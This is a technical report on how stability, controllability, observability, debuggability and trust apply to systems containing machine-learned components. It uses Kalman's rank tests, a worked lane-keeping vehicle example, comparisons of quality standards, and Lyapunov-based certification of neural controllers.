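# Stability, Controllability, Observability, Debuggability and Trust in Systems with Machine-Learned Components

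## What the five properties mean in ordinary systems, and what a learned component changes

Engineers judge whether a technical system is fit for use by its stability, controllability, observability, debuggability and trust. A stable system stays near its intended state or returns to it after a disturbance. A system is controllable if the available inputs can bring it to the state its operators want, and observable if outside measurements are enough to work out what is happening inside it. Debuggability is how easily people can find the cause of a wrong behaviour, fix it and show that the fix worked. Trust is willingness to depend on the system, and engineers want good reasons for it. The first three terms belong to control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. Debuggability comes from software practice, and trust entered engineering through the study of dependable computers.

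All five concepts developed around systems whose makers could write down either equations for the system's behaviour or a specification, which states what a component must do precisely enough that its behaviour can be checked. A learned component is a part whose behaviour a machine-learning procedure fits to data, instead of a programmer writing it, such as the network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera image. It comes with neither equations nor a specification. Engineers now build learned components into vehicles, medical devices and industrial robots alongside ordinary software, and they still need to know whether the whole system has these five properties.

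### Dependability, and how a fault becomes a failure

Dependability is the broadest of the standard notions. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines it as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. Because real systems fail, the paper adds a second definition for deciding whether a system that has failed is still dependable. Under this definition, a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Dependability was therefore a matter of rates and thresholds well before learned components became common.

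The taxonomy's dependability heading covers availability (readiness for correct service), reliability (continuity of correct service), safety (no catastrophic consequences for users or surroundings), integrity (no improper alterations) and maintainability (the ability to undergo modification and repair). A system has each of these to some degree, and its buyers have to state the degree they want, which they can get wrong. The planned replacement for the US air traffic control system at first had to stay below 3 seconds of complete outage a year, but the new contract of 1994 allowed 5 minutes. Avižienis and colleagues thought that no consensus had yet emerged on how to measure dependability in general.

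The most useful part of the taxonomy is a causal chain from fault to error to failure. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of the error. Suppose a programmer typed the wrong factor for converting pounds to kilograms into an infusion pump's program. The wrong factor is a fault, and it lies dormant as long as nurses enter weights in kilograms. The first weight entered in pounds activates it, and the program now holds a wrong body weight in memory, which is an error. If the pump delivers a dose computed from that weight, its service has failed. If a nurse re-enters the weight in kilograms before the pump starts, the error disappears and no failure follows. The chain also runs between components, since one component's failure is a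 fault for any component that receives its service.

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is for, which the written specification only describes. A service can therefore comply with its specification and still fail its users. The fault is then in the specification, and people may notice it only when they see the consequences. They also treat an attack as a malicious external fault, which succeeds only where the system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one do harm.

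### The state-space model and Kalman's two tests

Control theory starts from a model of the thing to be controlled. The engineer Rudolf Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), distinguished its inputs, which someone can change (the steering wheel of a car), from its outputs, which someone can measure (the speed on the speedometer). The state is the smallest collection of numbers that one must know now in order to predict, given the inputs to come, everything the system will do later. In the linear case, and in today's usual notation, the model is

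x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

where t counts time steps, x is a list of n numbers (the state), u holds the inputs and y the outputs. The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, B how the inputs push it, and C which combinations of state variables the sensors show.

Stability is easy to check in such a model. Without input, the state after t steps is Aᵗ times the starting state. It shrinks to zero from every starting state exactly when all eigenvalues of A, the factors by which the matrix scales the state along its characteristic directions, are smaller than 1 in absolute value. A feedback loop, in which the system's outputs change its later inputs, alters the matrix. If the controller sets u = −Kx, the state evolves by A − BK, and a good choice of K can make an unstable system stable. For nonlinear systems, engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like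 quantity that falls as the system runs. Machine-learning researchers also call a model stable if its outputs change little when its inputs, training data or training run change slightly, which is a separate property from the loop stability described here.

Kalman called a state controllable if some sequence of inputs brings the system from it to zero in a finite time, and a system completely controllable if this holds for every state. To see what that requires, write out n steps of the model:

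x(n) = Aⁿx(0) + Aⁿ⁻¹B u(0) + … + AB u(n−2) + B u(n−1)

The inputs appear only as multipliers of the columns of B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B. They can put the state anywhere if and only if those columns point in n independent directions, that is, if the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. Further steps add nothing, because once a step contributes no new direction, no later one does. (Kalman assumed that A is invertible, in which case reaching zero and reaching any chosen target come to the same condition.)

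A trolley on a rail passes the test. Its state is its position and speed. At each step, the position increases by the speed, and the motor adds u to the speed, so B = (0, 1) and AB = (1, 1). These vectors are independent, so one motor can control both position and speed. Kalman also gave a case that fails, in which two identical first-order units share a single input. The input pushes both in a fixed proportion and they decay at the same rate, so one combination of their states never responds to it.

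Observability has a similar rank test. After subtracting the known effect of the inputs, an engineer is left with the outputs Cx(0), CAx(0), CA²x(0) and so on, and can recover the initial state x(0) from them if and only if the matrix with rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. With a position sensor on the trolley, C = (1, 0) and CA = (1, 1), and the difference between two readings gives the speed. With only a speed sensor, C and CA are both (0, 1), and the engineer cannot work out where on the rail the trolley stands, however long the record. Gilbert (1963) observed that an unobservable system has modes of behaviour that cannot be determined from measurements of its available outputs.

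Both tests give a yes-or-no answer and require known values of A, B and C. The controllability test also ignores limits on the input. Kalman noted that when the input cannot exceed a fixed size, an unstable system can recover only from states within a bounded region along the directions in which its state grows.

A later result of his bears more directly on learning from data. Any linear system splits into four parts, according to whether the input affects them and whether the output shows them. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part that is both controllable and observable. A model built only from input and output records therefore reveals nothing about the other three. He also showed that two systems whose equations change over time can respond identically to every input although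 one is stable and the other is not. These results assume linear systems and perfect records. Machine learning works from finite, noisy samples and usually fits nonlinear functions, so there is little reason to expect the problem to be easier there.

### A lane-keeping vehicle

A small invented example shows where a learned component enters such a model. Let x(t) be a vehicle's sideways distance from the centre of its lane at step t, and let it follow

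x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t)

where u is the steering. Left alone, the vehicle drifts outwards by a further 20 per cent at each step. The controller steers against the drift with

u(t) = −0.7 x̂(t)

where x̂(t) is an estimate of x(t) that a learned model computes from a camera image. If the estimate is perfect, x̂(t) equals x(t), the two equations combine to x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t), and the deviation halves at each step.

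| Step | Deviation without steering (cm) | Deviation with steering and a perfect estimate (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 20.7 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 24.9 | 0.31 |

The state here is a single number, so Kalman's tests are trivial. With A = 1.2 and B = 1, the system is controllable, and with a perfect sensor (C = 1) it is also observable. A real vehicle's state would also need to include at least its heading, but the arithmetic would illustrate the same point. Everything in the example has an equation except the step from the image to x̂. No matrix C describes that step, because the image depends on the light, the rain, the age of the road paint and the shadow of the lorry in the next lane as well as on x.

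### Debuggability and trust have no such test

Nobody has given debuggability a definition comparable to a rank condition. Avižienis and colleagues do not include it in their list of attributes, where the closest is maintainability. They do distinguish solid faults, whose activation conditions can be reproduced, from elusive ones, which appear only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Most of the faults that remain in large, complex software are elusive. This makes ordinary software hard to debug, but programmers can usually assume that the fault is somewhere in the program's text. Once they find the place, they can read it, see why it is wrong, change it and run the program again.

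Avižienis and colleagues define trust, somewhat loosely, as accepted dependence. System A depends on system B to the extent that B's dependability affects A's, and A trusts B when someone has judged that level of dependence acceptable. A contract may record the judgment, but it can also be tacit, unthinking or, when there is no alternative to B, unwilling. They also suggest something close to a measure of trust, the extent to which A has no means of tolerating B's failures. By that standard the lane-keeping controller trusts its camera model completely, whatever its designers think of the model, because it has no other source for x and no fallback. Trustworthiness is whether the model deserves that trust. Both are distinct from reliance, which usually refers to what people do with a system's output, such as accepting, checking or overriding it.

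### What a learned component changes

In conventional design, each component has a written functional specification. For a learned component, training examples take its place, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains. Nobody knows how to define a car or the edge of a lane in terms of pixel values, so developers instead supply images labeled with the correct answers. They then rely on what the National Academies describe as an assumption of smoothness, that an input between training examples should produce a response between their labels. No set of examples covers every possible input, so this kind of specification is always incomplete. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, therefore has little to check the component against. *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning Vision Document* (McDaniel, Holz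 and colleagues, 2021), which reports on a US-German research workshop, still listed the question of which properties of a learned model to verify among the open problems. In practice, engineers have to rely on testing instead.

Specifications of ordinary software are often incomplete or mistaken too, and the 2004 taxonomy accounts for this. But an engineer who finds an omission in such a specification can write the missing clause, whereas with the camera model the engineer can only add examples, retrain, and see how the model's behavior changes.

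A wrong output from a learned component also differs from a programming mistake. Learned models are approximations, and the National Academies expect that perception systems built from them will never be perfect, so the rest of the design has to allow for some rate of wrong outputs. Suppose the camera model places the vehicle 30 cm too far to the left. No line of code contains the mistake, and the program did the arithmetic correctly. The wrong estimate comes from a very large set of fitted numbers, many of which also contribute to correct estimates. Machine-learning researchers call any wrong output an error, but in the dependability vocabulary this one is a failure of the camera model, and it reaches the steering as a fault.

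The cause may be a gap, a wrong label or an accidental regularity in the training data, and people sometimes find it. The National Academies, for example, mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background as evidence for a bear.

The model's behaviour therefore depends on its training data. Two camera models with identical code will steer differently if their developers trained them on different roads. The behaviour also depends on the training objective. Learning algorithms traditionally minimise the average loss, which is the mean penalty for wrong answers over the whole training set, so rare cases have little effect. If a training set has 9,900 images of dry road and 100 of snow, with the same penalty for each wrong answer, a change that corrects the model on 101 dry images but makes it wrong on all 100 snowy ones lowers the average loss, though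 a safety engineer may consider it disastrous. The National Academies recommend that developers set a separate accuracy target for each driving scenario and engineer the training data to reach it, which amounts to restoring part of the missing specification by hand.

Test results for a learned component hold only for conditions that resemble the data. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. It can occur because the training set missed part of the intended operating conditions. McDaniel and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system fails in unusual weather because it was never trained on it. The developers may also have trained on simulations because dangerous situations are hard to record. The mix of cases can also change, as when a veterans' hospital installs an imaging system that its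 makers trained on patients of a university hospital.

Ordinary systems also have limits of validity, and a good specification names the environment in which the system is to work. With a learned component, nobody has defined the limits of what it learned. A detector can raise an alarm when the vehicle leaves its operating conditions, but if that detector relies on learned perception, it makes mistakes of its own. Detectors of novel objects have a subtler weakness. A network tends to represent only the features its training task required, so the detector can miss an object that is new in some other respect. The National Academies conclude that the validity of these detectors depends on the training data having covered every important way in which the world may vary, which no one can check before deployment. Of the changes described here, this one seems the hardest to engineer around, because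 more testing of the same kind does not address it.

An adversary makes matters worse because they can make rare failures common. Suppose the camera model badly misplaces the lane in one out of 10,000 images from ordinary driving. That rate weights each possible image by how often it occurs on the road, but an attacker can change how often an image occurs. If they find one of the bad images and can produce it with a strip of paint on the asphalt, the model fails every time a vehicle passes, even though its failure rate in ordinary driving is still one in 10,000.

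Researchers have carried out attacks of this type in the real world, fooling vision systems with stickers and similar modifications. On RobustBench, a public benchmark that scores image classifiers on pictures an attacker has altered, the National Academies found that accuracy had not risen much above 70 per cent. Duplicate hardware protects against physical breakdowns because separate units mostly break down independently. Adding more models is a weaker defence against attacks because an attack that works on one learned model often works on others, as McDaniel and colleagues point out. They add that an attacker who can alter even a small part of the training data can strongly influence the resulting model.

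A claim that must hold against an attacker therefore has to specify which changes the attacker can make and bound the worst result any of them can cause. Some methods prove such bounds for small changes to an image's pixels, but according to the National Academies, these methods cover only narrow classes of attack and do not scale to large networks.

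## How standards and researchers have redefined quality for systems with machine learning

The buyer of a learned component has to tell the maker what counts as good enough, and an inspector has to know what to check, even without a full specification. Standards bodies, manufacturers and software companies have therefore drawn up lists of qualities for systems with machine learning. These lists overlap less than one might expect, and few of the qualities come with a way to measure them.

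### Three vocabularies

ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) is an international standard that defines a quality model for AI systems. It extends ISO/IEC 25010, a general model for software that groups qualities under eight headings, such as reliability and security. Much of the general model is unchanged. For example, Habibullah (2025) notes in *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems* that maintainability still consists of modularity, reusability, modifiability, analysability and testability.

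One addition is functional adaptability, the degree to which a system learns accurately from data or the results of its earlier actions and uses what it learned in later predictions. Another is robustness, the degree to which it stays correct whatever the circumstances. Transparency concerns the information people receive about the system. The standard also redefines functional correctness so that evaluators have to measure a system's incorrect outputs as well as its correct ones.

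Two further additions deal with control. User controllability is the degree to which a user can intervene in the system's functioning in good time, and intervenability is the degree to which an operator can do so to prevent harm. Both differ from Kalman's controllability, which asks whether some sequence of inputs can bring a system to any chosen state. A driver who can always grab the wheel of the lane-keeping vehicle has what the standard asks for, whatever the rank of any matrix. (ISO/IEC TS 8200 and ISO 26262 use the word controllability in senses of their own.)

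The general model already included analysability, which is close to debuggability and covers diagnosing the causes of failures. It also defined trust as users' confidence that the system will behave as intended. Marketing can raise that confidence without any change to the product. Companion documents cover the measures for all these qualities. Later in 2023, ISO replaced the general model with an edition that has nine top-level qualities, including a new one for safety, so the 2023 AI standard extends a version that is no longer current.

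*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) presents a different list, from engineers who have to get aircraft, trains and cars approved. Their group included Airbus, Thales, the French railway company SNCF and Renault. The group first tried to trace how each design choice, such as how to set a network's initial weights, affects the safety of the finished system, but training proved too opaque and complex. It settled for eight intermediate properties, which it considered necessary but not sufficient: auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, specifiability and verifiability.

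Specifiability is the extent to which a list of requirements can describe the system correctly and completely, which makes the existence of a specification a matter of degree. Global robustness is the ability to perform the intended function when inputs are abnormal or unknown, and local robustness is the extent to which similar inputs get equivalent responses. A camera model that places the lane 30 cm too far left in every image of a snowy road may be locally robust on those images, but it is not globally robust.

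The group considered only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, and it left out cybersecurity. It also looked for precedents among systems that regulators already accept. The Kalman filter, which estimates an aircraft's position from noisy measurements, resembles a learned component because its behaviour depends on data as well as code. Engineers validate it with tests from a standard written for that one function, which is possible because they know the statistics of satellite errors and other disturbances. Delseny and colleagues point out that validating machine learning this way would require a separate standard for each function.

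The travel website Booking.com built its quality model from scratch for its own engineers. *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (Chouliaras, Kiełczewski and colleagues, 2023) describes seven broad characteristics, which the company's web page *Subcharacteristic definitions* divides into 29 narrower ones. Operability is the extent to which people can control the system, for instance by disabling it, reverting it or uploading a new version. Monitoring is the extent to which they effectively observe relevant indicators and integrate them into the system's operation. Debuggability is the extent to which they can analyse the system's inner workings to understand why it behaves as it does.

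These are properties of a service that a team runs, and they suit a website well. If a new ranking model reduces bookings, the team can restore the old one. Reverting to last month's camera model does not help a vehicle that is already leaving its lane. The definition of debuggability also covers only understanding the cause of a fault, not repairing it or showing that the repair worked. Trust appears under responsibility, which Chouliaras and colleagues define as the level of trustworthiness and divide into explainability, fairness, ownership, standards compliance and vulnerability. Their model lists accuracy and availability elsewhere, although Avižienis and colleagues treated readiness for correct service as central to whether a system deserved trust.

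| Property | ISO/IEC 25059 | Delseny and colleagues | Booking.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | No entry; robustness is closest | No entry; local robustness is close to model stability | No entry; resilience and adaptability are closest |
| Controllability | User controllability, intervenability | No entry | Operability |
| Observability | No entry; transparency is closest | No entry; explainability is closest | Monitoring |
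| Debuggability | Analysability, in part | No entry; explainability covers part of it | Debuggability |
| Trust | Users' confidence | No entry | Responsibility |
| Measure supplied with the definition | None; companion documents | None | None for the property itself; expert scores for practices |

Booking.com's scores need some explanation, because they look like a measure of quality. Thirteen of its practitioners rated 41 engineering practices for their influence on each narrower quality, from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (addresses it), and the researchers took the median. They then stretched the scale, so that ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 became 1, 2, 6 and 24 points. For a set of practices X, the coverage of the quality model is

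f(X) = Σ w(c) · min(k, Σ u(p, c))

where the inner sum runs over the practices p in X and the outer one over the qualities c. Here u is the number of points, w the importance of the quality, and k the threshold at which the quality counts as covered, set at 24. Logging of metadata and artifacts has a rating of 3 for debuggability, so it supplies 6 of the 24 points. Three more practices with the same rating would complete the coverage. A team could reach that total without anyone ever having found the cause of a wrong output. The score can help a manager decide which practice to adopt next, but it measures the opinion of thirteen colleagues about practices.

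### What practitioners could not define or measure

Requirements engineers call these qualities non-functional requirements because they concern how well a system works rather than which tasks it performs. Habibullah and his colleagues at Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg asked practitioners how they handle these requirements. They interviewed 10 engineers and researchers, then analysed 30 survey responses. They also held group interviews with 19 people from five automotive companies. They recruited largely through their own contacts, so the percentages are weak evidence about the wider industry, and the difficulties that participants described are more informative.

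Interviewees said explainability, fairness and robustness were hard to measure because they were not quantifiable. Researchers do measure robustness, for example with the RobustBench benchmark, so interviewees probably meant that they lacked a measure a team could apply to its own product. Others mentioned missing baselines, the cost of rigorous testing, and requirements whose meaning varies by domain. Customers often had no expectations to start from. In the survey, 20 of 26 respondents agreed that customers' lack of awareness was a problem, and 16 said the same of engineers.

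People also disagreed about what a requirement applies to. In the survey, 72 per cent defined requirements for the whole system, 17 per cent for the model and 11 per cent for the data, while the interviewees tended to measure the model. If the requirement is a safe vehicle and the measurement is a camera model's accuracy, someone has to explain how that accuracy bears on the vehicle's safety.

The automotive interviewees found it hard to write complete requirements for perception systems in advance, and often worked from driving scenarios and descriptions of the intended operating conditions. Carmakers buy data and labels from suppliers, but the two sides had no common metric for how varied a data set is, and annotators labelled images inconsistently. Because training examples stand in for the specification, carmakers were in effect buying a specification whose contents they could not define.

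To compare these needs with research, Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2022), in *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, counted publications up to September 2021 in Scopus, a large database of academic papers. They searched for machine-learning terms together with each of 35 requirements. For some of the less common requirements, they read samples of titles and abstracts to estimate how many hits were relevant.

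| Requirement | Search results | Estimated relevant papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92,669 | not estimated |
| Trust | 1,965 | not estimated |
| Explainability | 706 | 621 |
| Maintainability | 277 | 42 |
| Traceability | 214 | 21 |
| Testability | 77 | 5 |
| Retrainability | 0 | 0 |

The interviewees had counted testability among the important requirements, so the estimate of five papers suggests real neglect. The estimates at the high end of the table are less reliable, because almost any machine-learning paper reports an accuracy. Papers on retrainability may be missing because researchers use other words for it, as Habibullah and colleagues suspect, and only one of the ten interviewees had raised it. Of this report's five properties, only trust is on their list of 35. Its definition comes from computer security, where a trusted system is one that people rely on, to a specified extent,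 to enforce a security policy. The list began with what interviewees thought important, so practitioners either do not think in terms of stability, controllability, observability and debuggability or use other words for them.

Software engineers count how many other parts of a program each part depends on, because changes are riskier where the count is high. Habibullah's thesis adapts this measure to machine learning by counting data files and model files as well as code files. A steering program that refers to two other code files and loads one camera model and one table of road data would score four, where a count of code files alone would give two. Habibullah and his colleagues computed the revised measure for ten popular open-source projects. It includes dependences on data and models that the older measure misses, but it doesn't reflect what is inside a model file, so retraining the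 camera model on wrongly labelled images would leave the score at four.

### Robustness, privacy and fairness as one property

Some researchers have looked for a common principle that would make the lists shorter. NITRD, the programme that coordinates US federal research on computing, held a workshop in 2019 at which participants suggested treating robustness, privacy and fairness as variants of one notion of stability, or instability. Standard definitions of the three do share a form:

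distance(F(z), F(z′)) ≤ L · distance(z, z′)

A small change from z to z′ must change the result F by no more than a limited amount, set by the constant L. For robustness, z is an input such as a camera image. For differential privacy, a widely used formal definition of privacy, z is the training set, and replacing one person's record must only slightly change the probability of getting any particular model. For individual fairness, z is a person, and two people who are alike in relevant respects should get similar decisions.

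The common form is useful in practice because a training method that limits the influence of each record both protects the people in the data and limits what an attacker can achieve by tampering with a few records. But someone still has to choose the distances, and most of the dispute about fairness is over that choice, since people disagree about which loan applicants are alike. Another common idea of fairness, equal error rates for different groups, does not fit the inequality because it compares averages over populations.

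The inequality also does not require the output to be correct. Suppose the camera model returns x̂ = 0 for every image. No attacker can change its output, its output reveals nothing about its training data, and its output is the same on every road, so the model is perfectly stable in all three senses. The control loop is still unstable, because the controller never steers and the vehicle drifts out of its lane.

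### Carrying control theory over to AI systems

In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) adapt definitions from control engineering. They describe any AI system by P(Y|X), the probability of each output Y given the input X, and classify systems by how this relation behaves over time. In a static system, the relation never changes. In a non-stationary system, it depends on the current input, but the system keeps no memory between uses. Ullrich and colleagues put ordinary transformers, the networks behind most language models, in this class. A dynamic system has an internal memory that its inputs keep updating, as in a recurrent neural network.

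The classification determines what a tester needs to record. A set of inputs is enough for a static or non-stationary system, but a dynamic system can respond differently to the same image depending on what came before, so the tester also has to control its history.

Ullrich and colleagues then define robustness, sensitivity and stability. A system is robust if P(Y|X) is the same under any two circumstances within ranges that the developer has specified, for example levels of sensor noise. Sensitivity applies to circumstances that should make a difference, such as a pedestrian's position for a route planner. When these circumstances change, P(Y|X) must change by an amount within a specified band, which rises with the size of the change in circumstances. Both definitions require the developer to write down which circumstances matter and over what range, which is useful in itself.

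Read literally, however, the robustness condition is too easy for a static system to meet. A camera model with fixed weights is a function from images to lane estimates. Fog changes the images it receives but not the function, so the model satisfies the condition even if it misplaces the lane in every foggy image. The definition would be more demanding if X stood for the scene in front of the vehicle rather than the model's input.

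Their stability condition applies to dynamic systems and follows the idea of a Lyapunov function. Let D(t) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(Y|X) at step t and at the step before, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when they are equal. After a disturbance, the system counts as stable if

D(t+1) − D(t) ≤ 0

at every step, so that the relation never changes faster than it did a step earlier. A steady drift passes this test. Suppose a camera model with memory gives normally distributed estimates with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and their mean moves 1 cm to the left at each step for the same image. The divergence between consecutive steps is then 1²/(2 · 5²) = 0.02 every time. The difference is zero and the condition holds, yet after 100 steps the estimate has moved by a metre. A Lyapunov function for the vehicle would measure how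 far it is from the centre of the lane, whereas D measures only how fast the model's behaviour is changing. Even a requirement that D shrink to zero would not be enough, because steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 cm and so on add up without limit.

The stability condition also does not apply to the camera model that always returns zero, because that model is static and has no memory. The vehicle that uses it still leaves the lane. The relevant memory is the vehicle's position, which lies outside the AI system as Ullrich and colleagues define it.

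They define neither controllability nor observability. They compare control inputs to interventions, which are deliberate changes to the process that generates the data, such as a traffic light turning red. But they note that interventions usually just happen to an AI system, whereas a controller can choose its inputs, and without that choice controllability cannot be tested. For observability, they compare monitoring to an observer, a program that control engineers use to estimate hidden states from inputs and outputs. They suggest that monitoring could similarly reconstruct a system's safety and reliability, as if these were states that no sensor can measure. In the linear case, an observer works because its designer has built in the matrices A, B and C, but the camera model has no C.

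## Stability of a feedback loop that contains a learned component

Whether the lane-keeping vehicle stays in its lane depends on the camera model, the controller and the vehicle together, so a stability claim has to cover the whole loop. The standard definitions of stability date from Aleksandr Lyapunov's work, published in 1892. They start from an equilibrium, a state the loop stays in once it gets there, such as driving exactly along the centre of the lane.

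An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if the state stays as close to it as one likes, forever, provided that it starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if every state that starts close enough also converges to it. A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable, because a small push leaves it swinging gently forever. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to the equilibrium. Ultimate boundedness, a weaker property, requires only that the state eventually enter and remain in a region of known size around the target.

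Engineers can often prove stability without solving the equations of motion, by finding a Lyapunov function V. This function assigns each state a number, which must be zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and lower after each step than before it. If V meets these conditions inside some region, and c is small enough that all the states with V(x) ≤ c lie in that region, then a state that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise. If V and the loop's equations are also continuous, the state must converge to the equilibrium because V keeps falling, so the set is part of the region of attraction. A state inside the region but outside the set is not guaranteed to converge, as V may fall for a few steps while the state moves out of the region. A loop may be stable even if engineers fail to find a Lyapunov function for it.

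When the vehicle's estimate is perfect, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function because each step halves the deviation x and so divides V by four.

### How much camera error the loop tolerates

Now let the estimate be off by e(t), so that x̂(t) = x(t) + e(t). The loop becomes

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − 0.7 (x(t) + e(t)) = 0.5 x(t) − 0.7 e(t)

If the error is never larger than ε in either direction, then |x(t+1)| ≤ 0.5 |x(t)| + 0.7 ε at every step, and repeating this t times gives

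|x(t)| ≤ 0.5ᵗ |x(0)| + 1.4 ε (1 − 0.5ᵗ)

The first term decays to zero, and the deviation settles within 1.4ε. With errors of up to 10 cm, the vehicle ends up within 14 cm of the centre. V(x) = x² still falls whenever the deviation exceeds 1.4ε, but it may rise when the deviation is smaller, so the loop is ultimately bounded but no longer asymptotically stable.

A constant error reaches this limit. If the camera model always places the vehicle 30 cm too far to the left, the vehicle settles 42 cm to the right of the centre. Independent errors with zero mean do less harm. If their standard deviation is 10 cm, the vehicle's position varies with a standard deviation of about 8 cm, whereas a constant error of 10 cm puts the vehicle 14 cm off. Camera models with these two kinds of error have the same root-mean-square error, so this common test score alone does not determine how the vehicle will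 drive.

The error may also grow with the deviation. A camera model whose training images mostly came from vehicles near the centre might report only a fraction g of the true deviation. Then

x(t+1) = (1.2 − 0.7g) x(t)

and the deviation shrinks only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. This requires g to be above 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286, and below 2.2/0.7, or about 3.14. Below the lower limit the steering is too weak to overcome the drift, and above the upper one the vehicle overshoots further each time. With g = 0.5, a deviation of 10 cm shrinks to 0.4 cm in 20 steps. With g = 0.2, it grows to 32 cm.

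The two calculations can appear to conflict. Suppose engineers test the model with g = 0.2 on images from within 10 cm of the centre. Its error there never exceeds 8 cm, and 1.4 × 8 is 11.2, so they might expect the vehicle to stay within about 11 cm. In fact it drifts out of the lane. The 8 cm bound holds only within 10 cm of the centre, and the loop does not keep the vehicle there. From 10 cm it moves to 10.6 cm, where the error is already larger. An error bound measured over deviations up to R is useful only if no step can lead out of that range, which requires

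0.5 R + 0.7 ε ≤ R, or ε ≤ R/1.4

For R = 10 cm, the largest allowed error is about 7.1 cm. A model that reports a fraction g has an error of up to (1 − g)R, so the condition again gives g ≥ 0.286.

### From a bound to a probability

Testing a camera model cannot establish that its error never exceeds ε. At best it supports a claim about how often this happens. Suppose the bound fails with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of the other steps. The probability that it fails at least once in 1,000 steps is

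1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

At 20 steps per second, 1,000 steps take 50 seconds. A 99 per cent chance of running for an hour without a failure would require the model to exceed the bound on no more than about one image in 7 million.

The vehicle can recover from a violation of the bound. A single error of 100 cm pushes it 70 cm from the centre, and each following step halves that deviation. Consecutive errors are worse. For example, if the model returns zero for ten steps, a deviation of 14 cm grows to 87 cm. Consecutive camera images look alike, so it is optimistic to assume that errors are independent. At the same overall failure rate, errors that come in bursts would affect fewer journeys but do more damage in each.

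A stability claim about this loop therefore needs a probability, a duration and operating conditions. For example, engineers might claim that the vehicle has a 99.9 per cent probability of staying within 50 cm of the centre for an hour on dry motorways in daylight. They would need new evidence for the claim after retraining the camera model.

### Certifying a neural controller with quadratic constraints

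Most certification research instead studies neural network controllers that receive the exact state. This problem is easier because the network's input is a handful of numbers instead of an image. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) addresses it for a linear system first.

A neural network alternates linear operations (multiplying by weights and adding constants) with a simple nonlinear function at each neuron. A common choice is tanh, which is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Yin and colleagues leave the linear operations as they are and replace each tanh by a sector, a pair of lines through the origin between which its graph must lie. If v is the neuron's input, w its output, and α and β are the slopes of the lines, the condition is

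(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0

Over all inputs, the slopes for tanh are 0 and 1. If v stays between −1 and 1, the lower slope rises to 0.76, which describes the neuron much more closely. The next step is to search for a Lyapunov function of the form V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive, along with a non-negative weight λᵢ for each neuron, such that

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) + Σ λᵢ (wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

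for every non-zero combination of states and neuron outputs, including combinations that the network could never produce. The real network satisfies all the sector conditions, so the sum is never negative and V has to fall. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, can search for P and the weights efficiently. A further condition keeps the ellipsoid V(x) ≤ 1 inside the range of states for which the assumed limits on v are correct. That ellipsoid then lies in the region of attraction.

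The same reasoning works for the lane-keeping vehicle if the camera model is treated as a single neuron. Suppose its estimate is correct for small deviations but levels off at 50 cm, so that x̂ = 50 tanh(x/50). Over all deviations, the lower slope is 0. That sector includes a model that always returns zero, which makes the loop unstable, so stability cannot be proved for the whole sector. For deviations up to 150 cm, the lower slope is 0.33, above the required 0.286, and V(x) = x² certifies the entire range. The actual region of attraction extends to about 175 cm. A wider range covers more starting states but describes the network more loosely, and Yin and colleagues suggest trying several ranges.

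One of their examples is a car travelling at 28 m/s. Its four state variables are its distance from the lane edge, its heading relative to the road, and the rates at which both change. The controller has 64 neurons and was trained by reinforcement learning. Their certificate allows for a steering limit of 30 degrees and for steering hardware that deviates from the command by up to about a tenth. It covers only a straight road, although the training included bends. Adding a constraint that uses the slope of tanh to relate its outputs at successive steps enlarged the certified ellipsoid to about 1.9 times the volume, judging by the determinants they give.

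The method also applies to a controller that receives sensor readings instead of the state x, as long as the readings equal Cx for a known matrix C. A camera image does not meet this condition.

### Learning the Lyapunov function

Ellipsoids often fit the region of attraction of a nonlinear system badly. Some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function, and *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) uses one such system as a test case. Many researchers therefore train a second neural network to serve as the Lyapunov function V.

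Training starts from sampled states. The loss penalises V wherever it is not positive or does not fall along the loop's motion, and the controller can be trained at the same time. An optimiser then searches for states that violate these conditions and adds them to the training data, and training resumes. Even when the search finds no more violations, the conditions may fail between the samples, so a verifier must check the whole region. It typically divides the region into boxes and computes an upper bound on the change in V within each box. If the bound is negative, V falls everywhere in the box. Otherwise the verifier splits the box and tries again, and any true violation it finds is added to the training data.

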